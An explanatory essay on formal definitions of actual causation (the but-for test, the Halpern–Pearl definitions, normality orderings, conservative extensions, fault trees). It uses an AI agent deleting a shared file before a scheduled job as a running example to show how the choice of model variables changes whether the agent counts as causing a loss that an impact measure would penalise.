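# How the choice of variables changes what an AI agent counts as having caused

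## What is an actual cause, and how is one read off a causal model?

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one brought about the other. "Faulty brakes caused last Tuesday's crash" is a claim of actual causation, whereas "smoking causes cancer" describes a general tendency, which holds even if one smoker's tumour had some other origin. Courts rely on actual causation when they decide who must pay for a loss. Philosophers have tried to define it since David Hume in the eighteenth century, and computer scientists took it up partly because a program that explains a failure has to identify what caused it. Most recent definitions use a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. Whoever builds the model chooses the variables, and a different choice can change which events count as causes.

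Suppose an AI agent deletes a file from a shared drive at noon, and a scheduled job would have deleted the same file at five. The agent seems to have caused the file to be missing that evening, since its command removed the file and left nothing for the job to delete. But the file would also have been missing that evening if the agent had done nothing.

A designer who penalises side effects must decide whether an agent causes a loss that was coming anyway. An impact measure is a score for how much an agent changes the world, which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward. Suppose the score covers whatever the agent caused. If it leaves out losses that were coming anyway, the agent can destroy anything that would eventually be lost, hours or years early, without penalty. If it counts them in full, the agent is penalised for an outcome that somebody had already scheduled. To choose between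 these policies, the designer needs a definition of "caused" and a model to apply it to. That model may well be the agent's own world model, which is its internal representation of its surroundings and how they respond to its actions.

### Variables, equations and interventions

The formalism comes from structural equations, which seem to go back to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s and are now standard in the social sciences. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2000; journal version 2005) applies them to particular events.

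A causal model M consists of a signature and a set of equations. The signature lists the variables and gives each one a range, meaning the set of values it can take. For the file, three variables will do, each with the range {0, 1}:

- A = 1 if the agent deletes the file at noon, and 0 if it does not;
- S = 1 if the job is due to delete the file at five, and 0 if it is not;
- G = 1 if the file is gone by evening, and 0 if it is still there.

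These are endogenous variables, which means that the model has an equation for each of them. Exogenous variables stand for whatever lies outside the model, such as the agent's instructions and the administrator's settings. One exogenous variable U is enough here. Its values are pairs (i, j), where i settles whether the agent deletes the file and j settles whether the job is due. The equations are

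A = i, S = j, G = A ∨ S,

where ∨ means "or": the file is gone by evening if the agent deletes it, or the job is due, or both.

A context u is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the story it is (1, 1), so A = 1, S = 1 and therefore G = 1. The definitions below assume models without feedback, in which the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. The context then fixes the value of every other variable, because we can solve the equations in that order.

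The equals sign behaves like an assignment in a programming language. A and S set G, and G does not set them. If a disk failure had destroyed the file, it would not follow that the agent had deleted it. This asymmetry matters once one asks what would have happened otherwise. An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations as they are. Replace A = i with A = 0, for instance, and S is still 1, so G comes out as 1. In symbols,

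(M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0](G = 1),

which reads: in model M and context u, if something set A to 0, G would be 1. An intervention on G, by contrast, leaves A and S where they were. Restoring the file from a backup at six does not undo what the agent did at noon.

Halpern and Pearl argue that using a causal model to find causes is not circular, because the equations express general knowledge (delete commands remove files), while the question concerns one file on one day. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add that once someone has picked suitable variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations among them, which one could in principle check by intervening on the system. Identifying which event caused which also requires what McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, calls a recipe, a rule for reading causes off a given model. Which models are suitable for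 the recipe is a separate problem.

### The but-for test

The oldest recipe is the one lawyers use. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and, but for the event, the outcome would not have happened. Formally, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if X = x and φ both hold there and X has some other value x′ with

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ,

where ¬ means "not".

In the file example, if A is set to 0, the job still makes G = 1, and if S is set to 0, the agent still does. Neither the agent's deletion nor the job is a but-for cause, so by this test no single event caused the file's loss. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, traces the problem to a 1925 law review article. Halpern and Pearl illustrate it with a house that burns down in one fire shortly before a second would have destroyed it. Juries readily name the first fire as the cause.

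The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair in 1973. He counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain depends, in the but-for sense, on the one before. This gives the right answer in some cases with a backup cause. In Hitchcock's example, Billy stands ready to throw a stone at a window but holds back because Suzy throws first and breaks it. Billy was watching her arm, not the stone, so he would still have held back if the stone had vanished in mid-air. The breakage therefore depends on the stone's flight, which depends on Suzy's throw.

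Unlike that Billy, the scheduled job runs at five whatever the agent does. The chain breaks at its last link, whichever intermediate event we insert after noon. If only the removal of the file's entry from the disk index had failed to occur, for example, the job would still have deleted the file at five.

This case matches the literature's standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The agent corresponds to Suzy and the job to Billy. If the model has one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, the bottle's equation is again an "or". Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't, so they would probably say the same of the agent and the job.

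### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl's idea is that an outcome that does not depend on its cause in the actual situation may still depend on it when other variables are held at chosen values. For example, the loss of the file depends on the agent if the job does not run. It is hard to decide which changes to the other variables are legitimate, because if every change were allowed, almost anything could be made a cause of anything. Their definition has three versions, original (2001), updated (2005) and modified (2015). In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) judge it the most influential definition in the field by citation counts.

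All versions of the definition share two conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have actually happened, and the cause must be minimal, meaning that it includes no unnecessary events. For example, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing does not count as a cause. A cause may consist of several events together, so each version uses a set of variables **X** with actual values **x**.

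For the updated definition, divide the endogenous variables into a set **Z**, which contains **X** and which one can think of as the causal path to the outcome, and a set **W** of variables off to the side. Then **X** = **x** is a cause of φ if there are alternative values **x′** for **X** and some values **w** for **W** such that

(a) (M, u) ⊨ [**X** ← **x′**, **W** ← **w**]¬φ, and

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [**X** ← **x**, **W′** ← **w**, **Z′** ← **z\***]φ for every subset **W′** of **W** and every subset **Z′** of **Z**,

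where **z\*** stands for the values the path variables actually have. Clause (a) is the but-for test under a contingency: put the side variables at **w**, change the candidate cause, and the outcome goes away. The contingency need not be real, since **w** can differ from what actually happened. Clause (b) is the safeguard. With the candidate cause back at its actual value, the outcome must hold even if only some of the side variables move to **w**, and even if any of the path variables stay at their actual values. Otherwise the change to the side variables, and not the change to the candidate, might be what removed the outcome.

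To test whether the agent's deletion is a cause, we put S in **W** and set it to 0. If A is then 0, G is 0, so (a) holds. If A is 1, G is 1 whether S is 0 or 1, so (b) holds too. A = 1 is therefore a cause of G = 1. The same argument with A and S swapped shows that S = 1 is also a cause. Under the updated definition, the agent and the job each caused the loss, although the job never touched the file.

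The original definition differs only in clause (b), which it requires to hold for the whole of **W** at **w** but not for every subset. The two definitions give the same verdict for the file, but different verdicts in a case from Hopkins and Pearl, which Halpern (2015) recounts in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. One man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire it. A third man loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the original definition, the first man's loading is a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in a contingency where the second man shoots and the third does not. Under the updated definition, one must also check the situation where the third man does not shoot and the second, as in reality, does not either. The prisoner then lives although the gun is loaded, so the loading is not a cause.

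Halpern's modified definition goes further and allows no unreal contingencies at all. One may freeze other variables, but only at the values they actually had. **X** = **x** is a cause of φ if there are a set **W** of other endogenous variables, with actual values **w\***, and alternative values **x′** such that

(M, u) ⊨ [**X** ← **x′**, **W** ← **w\***]¬φ.

There is no need for a clause like (b), because when **X** and **W** have their actual values, so does every other variable. As Halpern and Pass put it, A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some further fact.

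In the file model, the only other variable worth freezing is S, whose actual value is 1. (Freezing G itself at 1 does not help.) Setting A to 0 still gives G = 1, whether or not S is held at 1. So the agent's deletion is not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is the job. But setting both A and S to 0 gives G = 0, and the pair is minimal because neither event passes the test alone. Under the modified definition, the only cause of the loss is the conjunction A = 1 ∧ S = 1. Halpern calls each member of such a conjunction part of a cause.

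The versions are closer than these verdicts suggest. They agree whenever a single event is a but-for cause, which Halpern thinks is the most common case. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original and updated definitions. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates this result when it presents all three. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the modified definition. A designer who followed that suggestion and charged the agent for being part of a cause would charge it for the file under either version.

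The modified definition distinguishes this system from one that requires two approvals, where the file is deleted only if both the agent and the job request it. The equation would then be G = A ∧ S, with "and" in place of "or", and each event would be a but-for cause. The updated definition gives the same answer for both systems, two separate causes. Halpern counts the distinction in the modified definition's favour, but grants that it is arguably a merit of the older versions to call each event a cause outright when either would have sufficed.

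Some of his other examples are stronger evidence against the older definitions. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, the 17 supporters are causes of the victory and the 2 opponents are not. But if the ballot also includes a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, the opponents become causes too. This is because the definitions allow a contingency in which eight of the winner's supporters vote for the third candidate instead. An opponent who joined them would then produce a tie, so his actual vote secures the win. Under the modified definition, the opponents are not causes in either election, because those eight supporters did not actually switch.

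None of this proves that the modified definition is right, and Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes an ongoing cycle of proposals and counterexamples.

### Normality

Some of the counterexamples cannot be handled by any rule that uses only the equations. Suppose an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the equation is the same "or" that governs the file. The updated definition makes the antidote a cause of his survival, which most people find absurd. Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ordering to the model, which ranks possible situations by how typical or expected they are. A situation here is a full assignment of values to the endogenous variables, whether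 or not it obeys the equations, and some pairs of situations may not be comparable. What counts as typical can depend on statistics, law, morals, or the way a machine is supposed to work. The ordering does not change the equations or the counterfactuals. It requires that the witness, the altered situation in which the outcome goes away, be at least as normal as what actually happened. Survival depends on the antidote only in a situation where somebody poisons the coffee, which is not as normal as the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The ordering can also grade causes, and a cause with a more normal witness counts as a better cause.

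For the file, the only witness for the agent being a cause is the situation where neither the agent nor the job deletes anything. If the job is routine and the agent's deletion was out of character, this witness is more typical than what happened because the agent leaves the file alone, but less typical because the job does too. On Halpern and Hitchcock's rule of thumb, the two situations are then not comparable, so the agent is not a cause. If instead the job was itself a misconfiguration that nobody wanted, the witness is more normal than what happened and the agent is a cause again. It seems odd for an agent's responsibility for what it did at noon to depend on whether an administrator misconfigured the job.

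McDonald reports critics' objections that the ordering is psychologically implausible and that a better choice of model would make it unnecessary. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their approach makes actual causation partly subjective, but they don't consider this a problem. They hold that the equations capture the objective part of causation, and that people judge actual causes in order to assign responsibility, where norms are appropriate anyway.

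In any case, normality does not single out the agent. The situation that serves as witness against the agent is also the only witness against the job, so both receive the same grade. No recipe that works from the equation and the context could separate them, because exchanging A and S leaves both the equation and the context unchanged. The file model does not include the fact that noon comes before five. Hitchcock makes the same point about the bottle-breakers, whose three-variable model also fits a story in which both rocks land at the same instant and most people call both throws causes. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, likewise finds that the three-variable model cannot distinguish a situation where Suzy is the cause from one where Billy is.

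The modeller also chooses which variables are exogenous, and only endogenous variables can be causes or take part in a contingency. If the designer treats the job as background and folds it into the context, the model keeps A and G, but the job's deletion becomes a fixed circumstance that no contingency can remove. G is then 1 whatever A is, so the agent's deletion is no longer a cause of the loss, even under the updated definition, although the events on the drive are the same as before.

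The job did not delete the file, because at five there was no file to delete. This fact distinguishes the agent from the job, and it is the kind of true fact that Halpern and Pass's formula requires. If we hold it fixed and remove the agent's deletion, the file survives the evening. But a modeller can hold fixed only what the model has a variable for. In the three-variable model, S records that the job was due and G records that the file is gone, and no variable records which of the two deletions took place.

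## Can adding a variable turn a cause into a non-cause?

To record which of the two deletions took place, we can add two variables to the model of the file:

- AR = 1 if the agent's command removes the file, and 0 otherwise;
- SR = 1 if the job removes the file, and 0 otherwise.

A and S keep their equations, and the rest become

AR = A, SR = S ∧ ¬AR, G = AR ∨ SR.

The job removes the file only if the job is due and the agent's command has not already removed it. In the actual context A = S = 1, so AR = 1, SR = 0 and G = 1.

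There is still no cause under the but-for test. If A is set to 0, SR becomes 1 and the file is gone anyway, and if S is set to 0, the agent's command removes it.

Under the updated definition, the agent's deletion is still a cause, for the same reason as before. When S is in **W** and set to 0, whether the file is lost depends on the agent. The job, however, is no longer a cause. For the loss to depend on the job, the contingency has to stop the agent, for example by setting A to 0. The file then survives if S is 0, so clause (a) holds. But clause (b) requires the file to be gone when S is set back to 1, even if some path variables are held at their actual values. The actual value of SR is 0, and when A and SR are both 0, nothing removes the file, so clause (b) fails. Moving SR into **W** does not help. If SR is set to 0, clause (b) fails in the same way, and if it is set to 1, the file is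 gone whatever the value of S, so clause (a) fails.

The modified definition allows us to freeze SR at its actual value of 0. If we then set A to 0, the file survives, so the agent's deletion is now a cause by itself. The job is not even part of a cause, because any change that saves the file has to include A or AR, and either of those is enough alone.

| Test | Agent, three variables | Job, three variables | Agent, five variables | Job, five variables |
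|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | no | no | no | no |
| Original and updated HP | cause | cause | cause | no |
| Modified HP | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause | no |

Halpern gets the same verdicts for the bottle, where the two extra variables record whose rock hits it. With the extra variables, all versions of the HP definition agree with what most people say about both cases. He adds that the result is essentially the same if the modeller instead uses variables for the state of the bottle at successive times.

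Halpern, who credits the point to Hitchcock, notes that anyone who adds a variable must be prepared to intervene on it. It must therefore be possible for SR to be 0 when the job is due and the file is still there, perhaps because another program has locked the file. This would be impossible if SR were just shorthand for "the job was due and the agent's command had not removed the file". Both new verdicts depend on the possibility, since both calculations hold SR at 0 while the agent does nothing.

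### Adding variables without changing the system

If modellers may add any variable they like, they can get any verdict. Suppose we add a sync tool T = S, which also deletes the file whenever the job is due, and let G = AR ∨ SR ∨ T. The job is a cause again, but only because we have given it a second way to delete the file. Halpern excludes such cases by requiring the old variables to behave the same way in the larger model as in the smaller one.

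Formally, M′ is a conservative extension of M if it has the same exogenous variables, contains all of M's endogenous variables, and satisfies the following condition. For every context u, every endogenous variable X of M, and every setting **w** of the set **W** of all M's other endogenous variables,

(M, u) ⊨ [**W** ← **w**](X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [**W** ← **w**](X = x).

Halpern proves that the two models then agree on every causal formula that mentions only the old variables. The five-variable model is a conservative extension of the three-variable one, because A ∨ (S ∧ ¬A) is equivalent to A ∨ S. The model with the sync tool is not a conservative extension of the five-variable model, because if we set S to 1 and A, AR and SR to 0, the file survives in the five-variable model but not in the model that adds T.

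The requirement still leaves a lot of room. In an example that Halpern credits to an anonymous reviewer, lightning and a dropped match each suffice for a forest fire, and both occur. The modeller adds one variable, for a fire that the match starts in the absence of lightning. Under all three HP definitions the lightning is then a cause and the match is not, nor is it part of one. We can do the same to the file. Let N = 1 if the agent deletes a file that no job was due to delete, so that

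N = A ∧ ¬S, G = S ∨ N.

This too is a conservative extension of the three-variable model, since S ∨ (A ∧ ¬S) is again equivalent to A ∨ S, but it reverses the verdicts of the five-variable model. If we hold N at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, the file survives, so the job is a cause under the modified definition. The agent is not, because with S = 1 the file is gone whatever A is. The updated definition gives the same verdicts. The contingency S = 0 no longer shows that the agent is a cause, because clause (b) lets us put N back to 0, and then the file survives even though A = 1.

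One conservative extension makes the agent the only one of the two to count as a cause, and another does the same for a job that never touched the file. N is a plausible variable too, since a designer who wants to disregard losses that would have happened anyway might well define it. Halpern regards the forest-fire result as a feature, because adding that variable shows that the modeller is interested only in whether the fire was due to lightning. That seems right when the modeller is asking a narrower question. It is harder to accept when the answer determines who pays for the loss, because nothing in the three definitions favours AR and SR over N.

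### Verdicts that alternate without end

A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to defend the model behind the argument, and the other side must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2010) uses this example and treats stability as one consideration in defending a model. No model could be defended if the other side could always reverse its verdict by adding another variable.

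Halpern reports an earlier example from Michael Strevens, in which adding variables turns a cause into a non-cause under the philosopher James Woodward's definition. Frederick Eberhardt showed that the same can happen to general causal claims, such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern then proved a stronger result about the updated HP definition: there is an infinite sequence of models M₀, M₁, M₂, …, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 in every odd-numbered model and in no even-numbered one.

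His construction is abstract, but we can read the first three models as versions of the file case, where A is the agent's deletion and B = 1 means the file is gone by evening. The only exogenous variable is U, and U = 1 in the actual context.

**M₀** has only the variables A and B. Both are 1, and B does not depend on A. This is the file model with the job treated as part of the context rather than as a variable.

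**M₁** adds X₁, the job's entry in the schedule, which U sets to 1. The file now survives only if A and X₁ are both 0, so in this context M₁ has the same "or" structure as the three-variable file model.

**M₂** adds Y₁, a copy of the entry kept on a standby scheduler, with the equation Y₁ = X₁. Either scheduler deletes the file at five if the file is still there and that scheduler's entry is on. At half past five a watchdog compares the two schedules, and if they differ it restores anything the agent deleted.

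| Model | X₁ | Y₁ | B if A = 1 | B if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| M₁ | 1 (actual) | – | 1 | 1 |
| M₁ | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| M₂ | 1 (actual) | 1 (actual) | 1 | 1 |
| M₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In M₀ the file is gone whatever the agent does, so A = 1 is not a cause. In M₁, under the contingency X₁ = 0, whether the file is gone depends on what the agent does. If A = 1, the file is gone whether or not X₁ goes back to 1, so clause (b) holds and A = 1 is a cause.

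In M₂ the file survives the agent's inaction only in the last row, where X₁ and Y₁ are both 0. There are two ways to get there. If the contingency sets both variables to 0, clause (b) also requires B = 1 when A = 1 and only Y₁ moves to 0. But then the schedules differ, the watchdog restores the file, and B = 0. If the contingency sets only X₁ to 0 and lets Y₁ follow, clause (b) lets us return Y₁ to its actual value of 1, and again the schedules differ. Neither contingency works, so A = 1 is not a cause. (Under the original definition it still is, because that definition never tests half of a contingency.)

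Each model is still consistent with the one before it. Unless someone interferes with Y₁, it equals X₁, and the two rows of M₂ where Y₁ = X₁ match M₁. Unless someone interferes with X₁, it is 1, and the row of M₁ where X₁ = 1 matches M₀.

The same two steps can follow again. M₃ adds a variable X₂, actually 1, and the file also survives if A and X₂ are both 0. This gives the agent a new contingency, which nothing in M₂ rules out, so A = 1 is a cause. M₄ adds Y₂ = X₂ and extends the watchdog's check to the new pair. In general, in M₂ₙ with U = 1, B is 1 unless

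- A = 0 and some pair has Xⱼ = Yⱼ = 0, or
- A = 1 and some pair has Xⱼ ≠ Yⱼ.

In every even-numbered model, any contingency that removes B sets both variables in a pair to 0, and returning only one of them to its original value produces a mismatch. In every odd-numbered model, the newest X has no partner yet, so the contingency that sets it to 0 succeeds. Halpern notes that the construction can start from any model in which A = 1, B = 1, and the two variables are independent.

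The five-variable model and M₂ cannot both be complete descriptions of the same drive, because only one includes a watchdog and the drive either has one or doesn't. But someone who knows only the three-variable model cannot tell which extension further inspection will support, and the agent's deletion is a cause in only one of them.

### Normality as a brake

Halpern calls the theorem disconcerting but doubts that it causes trouble in practice. A child may at first believe that throwing a rock shatters a bottle and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Causal judgments should change as people learn more in this way. He argues that most features we haven't noticed matter only in highly abnormal circumstances, since otherwise we would probably have noticed them. His argument is persuasive for familiar objects like bottles, but weaker for a newly installed system whose administrators are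 still learning what affects what.

To make the argument precise, he adds the normality ordering and two assumptions. The first is that the extension doesn't change the old comparisons: a situation that results from setting old variables is at least as normal as the actual one in the new model if and only if it was in the old model. The second is that the new model respects the equations for the new variables. A model respects the equations for a variable V in a context if V's equation gives it some value in that context and no situation in which V has a different value is at least as normal as the actual one.

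Suppose that **X** = **x** is not a cause of φ in M, and that M′ is a conservative extension of M that respects the equations for every new variable. Halpern proves that **X** = **x** is then not a cause in M′ either, unless some smaller part of **X** = **x** was already a cause in M. Any witness in M′ would fall into one of two cases. If it gives the new variables the values that their equations would have given them anyway, they make no difference, and the old variables would have supplied a witness in M. If it gives any new variable a different value, the situation is not normal enough to count. This blocks the step from M₀ to M₁, which relied on setting X₁ to 0 when its equation gives 1.

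Adding variables can therefore turn a single event from a cause into a non-cause, as it did with the job under the updated definition, but not from a non-cause into a cause. When several events are considered together as one cause, Halpern shows that the verdict can go from non-cause to cause and back to non-cause, as in his election example, but it cannot go from cause to non-cause and back to cause.

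A voter chooses a candidate (V = 1), and two optical scanners record the vote (R₁ = V and R₂ = V). A further device combines their output (D = R₁ ∧ R₂), and the candidate wins if V, R₁ or D is 1. In this model R₁ = 1 is a cause of the win, because the win depends on it if V is 0. The pair R₁ = 1 ∧ R₂ = 1 is therefore not minimal, so it is not a cause. We now add E₁ = R₁ ∧ ¬V, which is actually 0, and let the candidate win if V, E₁ or D is 1. When V is set to 0 and E₁ is returned to 0, the first scanner's record is no longer enough for the win, but the two records together still are, through D. The pair becomes a cause. Finally, we add E₂ = D ∧ ¬V and let it replace D in the rule for winning. With V, E₁ and E₂ all at 0, the scanners can no longer affect the result, and the pair stops being a cause. The new variables respect their equations throughout.

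Halpern himself calls the assumption about new variables "clearly quite a strong one". A normality ordering ranks situations without regard to the context, and most witnesses disobey the equations in the actual context. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, for instance, we may imagine that neither child throws, although in the actual context both do. It isn't especially abnormal for two children not to throw rocks. Assuming that a model respects the equations for V therefore means assuming that, as far as V is concerned, what actually happened was the normal thing to happen. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable, because people tend to leave a variable out of a model precisely when it takes its expected value.

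The file example shows where it fails. In a model with only A and G, the agent's deletion is not a cause. Suppose an investigator then discovers the job and adds S. If the job was a misconfiguration that nobody wanted, S = 0 is more normal than S = 1, so the model does not respect the equation for S. Under the updated definition, the agent's deletion then becomes a cause even with normality taken into account. Investigators are likely to meet such cases often, since they look for unusual settings.

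The assumption also has an awkward effect on the modified definition. In the five-variable model, that definition counts the agent's deletion as a cause only because we can hold SR at 0 while A is 0 and S is 1. The job is then due and the file is there, but the job does not remove it, which violates the equation for SR. If that makes the situation too abnormal to count, the agent's deletion is no longer a cause by itself. The only remaining witness is the one where neither the agent nor the job acts, and it doesn't distinguish between them, just as in the three-variable model. Halpern endorses this kind of reasoning in another example, where an engineer diverts a train onto a parallel track that leads to the same station. He uses normality to avoid concluding that she caused its arrival, because it would be abnormal for the train to stay off the left-hand track with the switch set to the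 left. In the file example, the same reasoning removes the result that AR and SR were added to produce.

### What the modified definition preserves

The BSPS review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* reports that he presents the modified definition as his best. Under that definition, without any appeal to normality, stability holds in the opposite direction, so a single event that is a cause in one model remains a cause in every conservative extension of it.

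The proof takes a few lines. Suppose X = x is a cause of φ in (M, u). Then there is a set **W** of variables with actual values **w\*** and an alternative value x′ such that

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, **W** ← **w\***]¬φ.

This formula mentions only variables of M. If M′ is a conservative extension, it agrees with M on all such formulas, so

(M′, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, **W** ← **w\***]¬φ.

For the same reason, X = x and φ hold in (M′, u), and the variables in **W** still have their actual values **w\***. A single event satisfies minimality automatically. So X = x is a cause of φ in M′.

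The updated definition has no such guarantee because its clause (b) must hold for every way of returning path variables to their actual values. Each new variable on the path adds a test that a cause can fail, as the job did when SR became available. The modified definition has no clause (b), so a new variable only adds to the facts that we may freeze. A growing model can therefore gain single causes but not lose them, and the agent's deletion stays a cause in any conservative extension of the five-variable model.

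However, a cause under the modified definition is often a set of events, and adding variables can change which events belong to it. Suppose two events together are a cause in M. The formula that shows this still holds in M′, but the pair may no longer be minimal, because freezing a new fact may allow one of the events to pass the test alone. At least one of the two always remains a cause or part of one, but which one depends on the added variables. In the three-variable file model, the pair A = 1 ∧ S = 1 is a cause. Of the two, only the agent remains a cause when AR and SR are added, and only the job remains one when N is added.

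Whether the agent's deletion is part of a cause can also alternate indefinitely as variables are added. In M₁ the deletion is part of a cause under the modified definition, because the pair A = 1 ∧ X₁ = 1 is a cause. In M₂, X₁ = 1 is a cause by itself, because if we hold Y₁ at 1 and set X₁ to 0, the schedules differ and the watchdog restores the file. Y₁ = 1 is a but-for cause for the same reason. Since causes must be minimal, one that contains A = 1 can contain neither of them, and A = 1 is not a cause by itself, so the deletion is not part of any cause. In M₃ the deletion and the newest variable form a pair that is a cause, but in M₄ the deletion is again not part of any cause. A designer who holds an agent responsible for being part of a cause, to avoid excusing it in the three-variable model, gives up the stability that single causes have.

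### Equivalent models with different causes

The dependence on extra variables also matters to engineers, who routinely add intermediate events to their models. A fault tree is a diagram that uses "and" and "or" gates to show which combinations of component failures make a system fail. Engineers usually treat two trees as equivalent if the same component failures make the system fail in both. *Actual causality in fault trees* shows that equivalent trees can have different actual causes.

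Its example is a canal lock in Utrecht with a "fish doorbell". Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring when they see fish waiting, and the lock's operator can also watch the feed. The lock fails to open (LF) if the electricity fails (EF), or if the public (PF) and the operator (OF) both fail to act:

LF = EF ∨ (PF ∧ OF).

Suppose the electricity fails and the public does not ring, but the operator is doing his job. Under the original HP definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock's failure, because the outcome depends on it in a contingency where the power works and the operator does not act. Adding a variable for the failure of the whole alert system, with AF = PF ∧ OF and LF = EF ∨ AF, does not change which component failures stop the lock. But AF is actually 0, and when it is set back to 0 in that contingency, the public's failure makes no difference,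 so it is no longer a cause.

This has the same structure as the case of the loaded gun that nobody fired, which led Halpern and Pearl to update their definition. Halpern shows that adding a variable for the second man firing a loaded gun would also have resolved that case. Similarly, a variable for the neutralising of poison stops the bodyguard's antidote from counting as a cause. Halpern also proves that whenever a single event is a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one, some conservative extension stops it from being a cause under the original definition too. But the proof may need a new variable for every witness, and some of these variables have no natural meaning. Halpern also points out that Beer and colleagues, who used the HP definition to explain software errors, took their variables from the program's specification. He says it is unclear how one would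 automate the analysis without a principled way of adding more variables.

Under the updated definition, the public's failure is not a cause in either doorbell model. But the fault-tree paper finds another pair of models for which the updated definition gives different answers. In both trees, the system fails exactly when component e₁ fails, so the state of e₂ never matters. One tree expresses this redundantly as "e₁, or both e₁ and e₂". If both components fail, e₂'s failure is not a cause of the system's failure in the redundant tree, but it is in the other. The redundant tree has an "and" gate and an "or" gate that share an input. Only 10 of the 54 real-world trees in the benchmark the paper uses have such a pair of gates along some path.

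Halpern gives a more natural example, which he credits to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A switch connects a lamp to one of two batteries. Both batteries are in place, and the switch connects the second. If the model has variables only for the batteries, the switch and the lamp, the updated definition counts the first battery as a cause of the light, because the light would depend on that battery if the switch were set the other way. If the model also has a variable for the current from each battery, the first battery is no longer a cause. However, Halpern shows that an equivalent form of the lamp's equation suggests a different mechanism, in which the second battery acts as the switch. If the added variables describe that mechanism instead, the first battery remains a cause. He concludes that the modeller should include variables for the mechanism whenever more than one mechanism could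 produce the outcome, though he calls this a heuristic rather than a recipe.

The fault-tree paper treats the sensitivity to structure as a feature. An intermediate event is a real event that an engineer can interfere with, and it might occur without any of its listed causes if the engineers overlooked one.

Under the modified definition, this sensitivity disappears for fault trees. The paper proves that if we consider only component failures as possible causes, the verdicts depend only on which combinations of failures bring the system down, whatever intermediate events the tree contains. This is because fault trees have no "not" gates, so undoing some failures can only undo further failures downstream. An intermediate event that did not happen would still not have happened, so freezing it at 0 changes nothing. Freezing an event that did happen at 1 can only help to keep the system down.

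This theorem does not cover the file case because SR = S ∧ ¬AR contains a "not". The job did not remove the file, but it would have if the agent had left the file alone. Freezing SR at 0 therefore makes a difference, which is why the agent's deletion becomes a cause under the modified definition. The same is true for any backup that acts only if something else has not acted first.

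## How does the coarseness of the variables change the verdict?

Adding SR put a further event into the model. A modeller can also keep the same events and change only how finely the variables describe them. G has one value for a file that is gone by evening and another for a file that is still there. Suppose we replace it with H, the hour at which the file vanishes, which can be noon, five or never. Halpern and Hitchcock call such a variable a refinement of G, because each value of G corresponds to a set of values of H: G = 1 to noon or five, and G = 0 to never. The equation for H is

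- H = noon if A = 1;
- H = five if A = 0 and S = 1;
- H = never if A = 0 and S = 0.

In the actual context H is noon, and if A is set to 0, H becomes five. The agent's deletion is therefore a but-for cause of the file's vanishing at noon, and it is a cause under every version of the HP definition. The job is not a cause under any version, because it can only make the file vanish at five. A three-variable model can thus separate the agent from the job when the outcome is H, which it could not do when the outcome was G.

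But we have changed the question from whether the file is gone by evening to when it vanished. We can still ask the refined model what caused H to be noon or five, because the HP definition accepts outcomes that combine events with "and", "or" and "not". Without the agent's deletion, H would be five, so the deletion is not a but-for cause of this combined outcome. The HP verdicts are also the same as in the original three-variable model. The agent caused the file to vanish at noon, but by the but-for test it did not cause the file to be gone by evening. These claims are consistent, but a designer has to decide which outcome to penalise. A user who needed the file at three o'clock lost it because of the agent, while a user who would not have looked for it until the next morning would have lost it anyway.

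### One variable for both tracks, or one for each

The verdict can also depend on the coarseness of a variable between the cause and the outcome, as in the case of the engineer who diverts a train. The train takes the left-hand track unless she flips the switch, and both tracks lead to the station.

Let F = 1 if she flips the switch, and let D = 1 if the train arrives. With a single variable T for the track, the equations are

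T = right if F = 1, T = left if F = 0, and D = 1 for either value of T.

No setting of F and T stops the train, so flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival under any of the definitions.

Now use a separate variable for each track, with L = 1 if there is a train on the left-hand track and R = 1 if there is one on the right-hand track:

L = ¬F, R = F, D = L ∨ R.

In the actual context, F = 1, L = 0 and R = 1. If we freeze L at 0 and set F to 0, then R is also 0 and no train arrives. Flipping the switch is now a cause under the modified, original and updated definitions. Only the but-for test gives the same answer for both models, because the train would still arrive if she left the switch alone.

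McDonald argues that the right choice of variables depends on what could have been different. If there can be only one train, it can't be on both tracks at once, so a single variable should represent both possibilities. If there could have been a second train, both tracks could have been occupied, and each can have its own variable. She notes that the second model contradicts common intuition, because the train arrives either way. Philosophers disagree about what determines these background possibilities.

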